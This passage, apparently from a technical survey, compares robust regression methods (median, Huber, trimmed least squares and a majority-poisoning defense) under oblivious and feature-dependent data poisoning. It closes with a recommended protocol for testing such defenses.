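Median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, shows what this does to the fit. Take one feature equal to 1 or −1 and no constant. The fitted slope is then the median of the ratios $y_i/x_i$. Large oblivious errors push about as many ratios up as down, so the median stays among the clean ones. Matched errors push them all the same way. With 10,000 records and clean noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope errors are:

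| False responses | Oblivious errors (typical) | Matched errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.016\sigma$ | $0.32\sigma$ |
| 40% | $0.021\sigma$ | $0.97\sigma$ |
| 90% | $0.13\sigma$ | Any size the attacker likes |

A hundred times more data would divide the middle column by 10 and leave the last column unchanged.

The adaptive thresholding method is even more vulnerable, because it keeps many false records and relies on their errors cancelling out. With the theorem's settings and 10,000 records per round, each interval is at least $77\sigma$ wide. An attacker could add errors of $70\sigma$ to 10% of the responses, giving each error the same sign as the record's feature. Every record would then fall in the first interval, so the method would keep them all and return the OLS fit, with a slope error of about $5.6\sigma$. Errors of the same size with random signs would typically shift the slope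 by $0.2\sigma$. A user could choose narrower intervals, but the theorem would not cover them.

These attacks do not change the features. In their 2026 paper on adaptive contamination, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that median regression has error of order $\sigma(\sqrt{d/N}+\varepsilon)$ when only the responses can be corrupted. They note that its error is unbounded if the attacker can add complete records, even with a single feature.

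### Attackers who have never seen the data

An attacker can make the errors depend strongly on the features without seeing any training records. The corruption from StatP and Flip is therefore not necessarily oblivious, even though both attacks work without the training set.

Suppose a dose rises with body weight, from 0.1 for the lightest patients to 0.9 for the heaviest, on a scale from 0 to 1. StatP and Flip both produce light patients with a dose of 1 and heavy patients with a dose of 0. The errors are about +0.9 for the lightest patients and −0.9 for the heaviest, so all of them flatten the fitted line.

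An attacker needs to know very little to do this. An attacker who knows that heavier patients usually need more of the drug can invent light patients with high doses and heavy patients with low ones.

StatP also breaks the theorems' assumptions about the features, since it puts its records in corners of the feature space where few real records lie. Flip copies the features of real records, but it selects those records by their responses.

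Huber regression's success against Flip on the warfarin data is not evidence for the oblivious theorems. Müller and colleagues added only 2% poison, and the features were ordinary. Because Huber loss caps the influence of each error, this few records can shift the fit only slightly, even when every error has the most damaging sign.

### Faults that fit the assumption

Accidental faults fit the oblivious-noise model better than poisoning does, though fewer of them fit than one might expect. The second theorem of d'Orsi and colleagues allows each record's error to have its own distribution, as long as that distribution is symmetric about zero and gives the record a sufficient chance of being clean. The features may therefore affect the size of an error but not its sign.

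These faults satisfy the condition:

- Electrical interference adds spikes to a sensor's readings, upward as often as downward.
- A sensor becomes noisier in hot weather but does not read high or low on average.
- The measurement noise has very heavy tails. The 2019 thresholding paper covers Cauchy noise, which does not even have a mean.

These do not:

- A clerk misplaces the decimal point. This multiplies the dose by 10, so the error is larger for patients who need more. If it happens to a random 2% of doses, OLS inflates every weight by 18% on average.
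- A sensor sticks at its maximum, or software records missing values as zero.
- One clinic overstates its doses and mostly treats older patients.

Errors that always have the same sign but are unrelated to the features are a borderline case, because they shift only the intercept. The thresholding paper avoids this problem by not estimating an intercept.

In *Model Residuals as Shields*, a paper on protecting electricity grids, Lin, Roy and colleagues corrupted four datasets of 8,000 to 9,800 clean records so that half of the training data was false. When they added random noise to the responses, Huber regression's test MSE was at most 7% above that of a model trained on the clean records alone. When they instead added 2 to the responses, on a scale where clean values run from 0 to 1, the MSE was 86 to 296 times the clean model's, and with Flip it was 16 to 36 times. The random errors were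 also smaller than the others, so their lack of direction explains only part of the difference in MSE.

The 2019 paper lists click fraud and fraudulent ratings as applications of the oblivious model. These fit poorly because someone promoting a seller raises the ratings of that seller's products, and a model's features usually describe the products, so the corruption depends on the features. In the 2026 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues say that the oblivious model has "quite restricted implications in practice".

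### Trimming under random and directional noise

Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, tested trimming on both kinds of corruption. Their regression predicts costs, and a second program uses them to make a decision. In the main comparison, the regression predicts the cost of each link in a 4×4 grid from 20 features, and the program picks the route between opposite corners with the lowest predicted cost. They measured regret, which is how much more the chosen route truly costs than the best one.

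The training data consisted of 400 records, some of them corrupted, and 100 known to be clean. The random test added Gaussian noise to the costs of 20% of the 400 records. The directional test shifted the costs of 40% of the records by a fixed amount, in whichever direction would most easily change each record's best route. That direction depends on the record's true costs, so the corruption is adaptive.

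Trimmed least squares ran for three rounds and knew the true corruption rate. The table gives the average regret over 50 runs:

| Method | Random noise, 20% | Directional noise, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| Huber regression | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| Trimmed least squares | 0.854 | 0.898 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Least squares on clean data | 0.826 | 0.826 |

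Trimming was the best method under random noise, where it removed 79% of the regret caused by the corruption. It was also the best on a set of randomly generated decision problems with 30% of the records corrupted. But it was the worst method in the table under directional noise, where it more than doubled the regret caused by the corruption and did worse than plain least squares in 84% of runs.

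Zhang and colleagues explain that the directional shifts were small compared with the ordinary noise, so trimming discarded clean records as often as false ones. Their own method uses the 100 clean records to estimate how each training record affects the decisions, and gives less weight to the harmful ones instead of looking for large residuals. Its advantage over least squares under directional noise was small, at 0.851 against 0.859.

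The experiment does not isolate the effect of direction, because the corruption rate and the size of the errors also changed. The random noise had a standard deviation of 2 in each of the grid's 24 costs, which gives a typical total length of about 10, while the directional shift had a total length of 1.5. The random errors were therefore much easier to see, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two kinds of noise as similar in scale. The results also concern regret, which can rise when predictions barely change, so they don't show how much trimming would have raised the MSE.

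A small, targeted error is not always harmful either. In another test, the attacker changed each false record just enough, within a size limit, to alter the best decision for that record. On the randomly generated problems, least squares had a regret of 0.352, compared with 0.351 on clean data.

### A defense for majority poisoning

Lin and colleagues designed their defense for poisoning rates above 50% and tested it at rates up to 90%. It divides the training data into two groups, fits a smooth nonlinear model to the first, and adjusts the division to maximize that model's average error on the second. Each record starts with a weight halfway between the groups, and gradient ascent moves the weights until the program can round them to one group or the other.

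When at least half of the data is poisoned, the larger or more orderly group may be the poisoned one. The defense therefore fits a model to each group and checks which model better predicts 10 records known to be clean. The extra assumption that such records are available lets the defense go past the usual limit of 50%.

The trusted records also set the smoothness penalty, which turned out to be essential. A flexible model can weave between clean and false records and fit some of each. The table shows the test MSE at a poisoning rate of 50%, as a multiple of the MSE of a model trained on the clean records alone. Each range covers the four datasets:

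| Attack | iTrim | New defense, standard penalty | New defense, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 43–95 | 1.6–22 | 1.0–1.8 |
| Optimized gradient attack | 45–129 | 1.5–33 | 1.3–3.4 |
| Adding 2 to responses | 218–971 | 7–277 | 1.0 |

Most of the success on the last attack thus comes from tuning the penalty. The comparison with iTrim is somewhat uneven, because its results in the table use the standard penalty. Lin and colleagues say that tuning did not help the other methods enough, but they don't report those figures.

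Above 50%, Lin and colleagues gave iTrim the same 10 records and the same tuning. iTrim then did better than the new defense against the optimized attack on two of the four datasets. They did not test Flip above 50%, because it makes at most one false record from each real one.

Two candidate models are enough only if the poison follows a single pattern. At a poisoning rate of 90%, an attacker could add nine false datasets, each as large and as consistent as the real one but with a different relationship between features and responses. A learner would then need at least 10 candidates to be sure of including the right one. None of the attacks in the paper does this or was designed against the defense.

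### How to test a robust regression

A useful test needs attacks that exploit different weaknesses:

| Attack | Weakness it tests |
|---|---|
| Flip and StatP | Large errors that depend on the features |
| Gradient attack from several starting points | Many records pulling together, with high leverage |
| Stealth attack at several values of $\tau$ | Poison with ordinary residuals |
| Identical false records in a rare category | Clean records that trimming can discard as a group |
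| Attack computed through the defense itself | Weaknesses specific to that defense |

Random noise belongs in a test of a defense only as a control, and the fairest control reuses the errors of a real attack. The tester measures each poisoning point's residual from the clean fit, shuffles these residuals among the poisoning points, and recomputes the responses. This preserves the features and the error sizes but changes which error goes with which features. If the defense withstands the shuffled attack but fails against the original, its success depended on the errors canceling out.

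The budgets should start at zero, since Müller and colleagues require that a defense not spoil clean data. Lin and colleagues ran this check. SEVER, at its default setting, discarded 76% of the clean records in every dataset, though this raised the test MSE by at most about 10%. iTrim discarded none on two datasets and 377 and 652 records on the others. (Its code must differ from the printed rule, which cannot choose zero.)

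The next budget should match what one participant could supply, such as 2% for the warfarin data. The tester can then raise the poisoning rate until the defense fails, and report the rate at which it failed. At each step, the tester should set the defender's assumed rate too low in some runs and too high in others. When comparing two attacks, the tester should fix both the number of false records and the size of their errors, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

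Tests of a defense should increase the attacker's knowledge in three stages. In the first, the attacker has only substitute data, preferably from a different source than the training data, such as another hospital. In the second, the attacker knows the training data and the learner but not the defense. In the third, the attacker also knows the defense and its settings, including any trusted records. If the defense uses random starts or random cutoffs, the third stage should include many runs, because an attacker can repeat an attack that works only occasionally.

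The tester should measure the defended model's MSE on clean test data and compare it with the MSE of both the unpoisoned model and the undefended poisoned model. If the data contain rare categories, the tester should also report the error for each category.
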